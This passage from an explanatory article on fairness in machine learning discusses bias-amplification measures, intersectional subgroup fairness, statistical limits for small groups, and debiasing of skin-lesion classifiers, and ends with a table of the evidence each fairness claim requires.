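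Absolute values matter because increases and decreases in bias otherwise cancel out. In one of the paper's tests, a model raised one bias score by 0.61 and lowered another by 0.60, and the older measure showed almost no amplification. Combinations of attributes also matter. In another test, Zhao and colleagues marked digits with white corner pixels. Each pixel was equally common in two groups, but certain pairs of pixels were not. One pair went with one group in 80% of the training images and 99% of the predictions. The single-attribute measures gave 0.0, and one version of the new measure gave 9.2.

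Measuring amplification over combinations of attributes also changed the assessment of debiasing methods. On COCO, a method that trains on a selected subset of the images moved single-attribute amplification from −0.6 to 0.3, the closest to zero of any method, but amplification over combinations rose from 14.5 to 17.2. It is unclear how much of that increase comes from a new dependence on combinations, because average precision also fell, from 53.4% to 48.5%, and the measure averages absolute differences, so random errors in rare combinations raise it. On imSitu, the same method reduced amplification over combinations from 37.5 to 16.2.

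A bigger difficulty arises when the training and test data differ, as they do by design in most debiasing benchmarks. A model that exactly reproduces a 99% training bias has zero amplification, while one that ignores the bias and labels an unbiased test set correctly scores badly because its predictions depart from the training proportions. This happened on FB-CMNIST, the digits with two colour biases. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* reports that, at a bias of 99%, GMBM, which uses separate networks to learn the biases, greatly improved accuracy, but Zhao and colleagues' measure rose from 14.5 to 26.7.

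The GMBM paper therefore introduces *scaled bias amplification*, which compares the predictions with the test set's true labels instead. For each group and attribute, it takes the absolute difference between the predicted and actual shares, divides it by roughly the square root of the number of test images with that attribute, and averages the results; lower scores are better.

| Dataset | Standard training | GMBM | BAdd |
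|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| CelebA | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1.39 |
| FB-CMNIST, 90% bias | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| FB-CMNIST, 95% bias | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| FB-CMNIST, 99% bias | 1.07 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

GMBM's score barely changes on CelebA and is almost the same as BAdd's on the digits. BAdd was more accurate than standard training on faces that conflict with either the lipstick or the make-up bias, but its amplification score nearly quadrupled, to 1.39. Accuracy on conflicting images can therefore improve while amplification gets worse, so reporting only one of them is risky.

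The scaling is questionable, though. The paper introduces it to keep noisy estimates for rare attributes from dominating the score, but dividing by the square root of the count gives rare attributes more weight. An attribute with 100 test images gets ten times the weight of one with 10,000, even though its estimated share is about ten times as noisy. The score also depends on the size of the test set. Using four times as many images in the same proportions would halve it, so scores from different datasets are not comparable.

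Neither version of the measure detects label bias. In the hiring example, the model that copies the records amplifies nothing.

### People belong to several groups

A test that swaps the background behind a car has a well-defined correct answer because the car stays the same. Changing only a person's race or gender has a much less clear meaning, since both can affect schooling, work and health. The corresponding test for people therefore often needs a moral or legal judgement about what should stay fixed.

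Gender labels in CelebA and COCO also record only what an annotator or caption writer thought about a photograph. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this about their own data and warn that such labels reinforce the mistaken idea that gender identity is visible. Even if a model is equally accurate for people whom annotators perceived as men and as women, it may not be equally accurate for people grouped by how they describe their own gender.

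People also belong to several groups at once. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) distinguishes *marginal* fairness, which compares groups defined by one characteristic, from *intersectional* fairness, which also covers combinations, such as white women over 60. The best-known example of the difference comes from Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In a population divided equally by race and gender, a classifier selects black men and white women and nobody else:

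| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can reject every black woman and every white man yet have equal selection rates when race and sex are checked separately. Measuring the effect of each bias separately on UrbanCars can miss the same kind of problem when the measurement averages over the other biases.

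Kearns and colleagues therefore require that, for every subgroup in a large collection,

subgroup's share of the population × difference between its selection rate and the overall rate ≤ γ

The score for Black women in the example is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Multiplying by the share keeps tiny groups from making the rule impossible to check, but it gives them little protection. If the classifier rejected everyone in a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population, the score would be only 0.005. The rule for false positives (unqualified people whom the model accepts) works the same way, except that the share counts only the subgroup's unqualified members.

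Checking all the subgroups is hard because *d* two-valued characteristics define 2*ᵈ* combinations, and numerical ones define many more. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violation is as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient solution in the worst case. But ordinary learning methods often work in practice, so the researchers train a second model, the auditor, to look for the subgroup with the worst violation. They then train the classifier with a penalty for the violations found so far, and alternate between the two steps.

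The experiment used data on 1,994 US communities to predict which had high rates of violent crime, with 18 protected attributes that mostly describe race. Always predicting a low rate would be wrong about 30% of the time. The trained classifiers ranged from about 12% error with a fairness violation of 0.025 to 21% error with no violation. A violation of 0.025 is large enough to matter. If low-crime communities in one subgroup make up 10% of the data, it allows their false positive rate to differ from the overall rate by 25 percentage points.

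In a follow-up on four datasets, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) found that classifiers with equal false positive rates for each single characteristic often still violated the subgroup rule, so the problem is not limited to invented examples. Both studies measured fairness on the training data, so they don't show how well it would hold for new people. Some researchers still check one characteristic at a time. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025), for instance, reports its gaps that way and states that equalising them doesn't limit the gaps between combinations of characteristics.

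Small subgroups limit what any audit can find. If a model rejects half of all applicants, it will reject all four members of a subgroup by chance one time in 16, or about 6% of the time. This is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so no result in a group of four could show that the model disadvantages it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates this limit for different group sizes and overall rejection rates.

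*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) includes the uncertainty in its measure, the *significant excess*. This is the distance between zero and the nearest end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. Suppose the overall selection rate is 50% and a model selects 15 of the 50 people in a subgroup. The gap is 20 points and its 95% interval runs from about 7 to 33, so the significant excess is about 7 points. If the model selects 6 of 20 people, the gap is the same, but the interval just includes zero, so the significant excess is zero.

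The paper also uses a related test during training to stop a model from sacrificing accuracy to correct gaps that are only noise. It reports a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than earlier methods when subgroups are small. An auditor could mistake a zero for proof of fairness, even though the 20 people in the example may face exactly the same disadvantage as the 50.

### From a benchmark to a clinic

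Research on skin-cancer images shows that a remedy for bias can perform differently in a constructed test than on data from another source. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, studied networks that classify lesions as benign or malignant. They report AUC, the probability that a network scores a random malignant lesion higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%. In earlier work, networks had reached an AUC of 71.1% on images with a black box covering the lesion and at least 70% of the picture. Replacing the rest of each picture with an average background lowered the AUC to 59.8%, so the networks had been using the area around the lesion.

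Bissoto and colleagues then labelled 2,594 images by hand for seven artefacts that might be responsible: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink marks and patches on the skin. None correlated strongly with the diagnosis. The networks may have combined several weak cues, as in the additive rule, or used something that nobody had labelled, such as a subtle difference between cameras. The researchers thought the second explanation was more likely. If they were right, correcting for the seven artefacts would not fix the main problem.

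For a clearer test, they built *trap sets*, in which the artefacts strongly predict the diagnosis in training but the correlation is reversed in testing. They applied a method that trains a classifier to detect each artefact and reverses its training signal, so that the main network's features lose information about the artefact. They also tested the networks on the Atlas, a separate teaching collection of dermoscopic images, taken through a skin microscope, and ordinary clinical photographs. The results for one network, ResNet-18, are in percent AUC.

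| Training | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.7 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
| Average background | 62.4 | 70.5 | – |
| Artefact signal reversed | 51.4 | 76.0 | 68.2 |

The average background gave the best result on the trap test but the worst on the dermoscopic Atlas images, so anyone who used the trap test to choose a remedy would have picked the wrong one for those images. Reversing the signal improved all three results, but the gain on clinical photographs was about as large as the variation between runs.

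The artefacts also vary between image sources. The Atlas has no gel borders or patches, and the score of a network trained to detect rulers in the first dataset fell from 98.2% to 70.3% on the Atlas. A clinic using a model debiased elsewhere may have artefacts that the debiasing did not cover.

The Atlas is a teaching collection, and this study grouped images by artefact rather than by patient. To show that debiasing helps at a new site, researchers would have to run the original and debiased models on the same patients there, confirm the diagnoses independently, for example by biopsy, and report errors separately for different kinds of patient. Even then, the result would cover only the model's predictions, and the effect on care also depends on how doctors use them.

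There is still a good argument for artificial tests. An ordinary test set usually contains the same spurious correlations as the training set, so a debiased network may score lower on it than a biased one. Bissoto and colleagues built their trap sets for this reason. The researchers who measured the true gap in image segmentation needed clean labels to do it, and real projects lack these. Without a known answer, it is hard to tell whether a fall in accuracy means that the remedy removed a shortcut or damaged the model.

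This argument justifies using controlled tests to check whether a remedy does what its designers intended, but it doesn't justify skipping the later steps, because the answer is known only for the biases that someone built in. The table lists the evidence that different claims require.

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The model relies less on the tested biases | Accuracy in every group before and after the remedy, on test data where the biases vary independently |
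| The remedy has not strengthened another bias | The same comparison for biases held out from the remedy |
| The method suits ordinary data | Tests with weak biases, rare biases and no bias |
| The model judges qualified people correctly | Outcomes checked independently of past decisions, including outcomes for people those decisions rejected |
| The model meets a fairness criterion | Selection and error rates for each group, with a reason for choosing that criterion |
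| The model does not amplify a bias | Predicted and true shares for combinations of attributes, on the same test data |
| No subgroup is at a disadvantage | Results for combinations of characteristics, with group sizes and confidence intervals narrow enough to rule out a serious gap |
| The benefit carries over to a new site | The original and debiased models compared on the same people at that site |
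| The model's use is fair | The decisions people make with it, and what happens to those affected over time |
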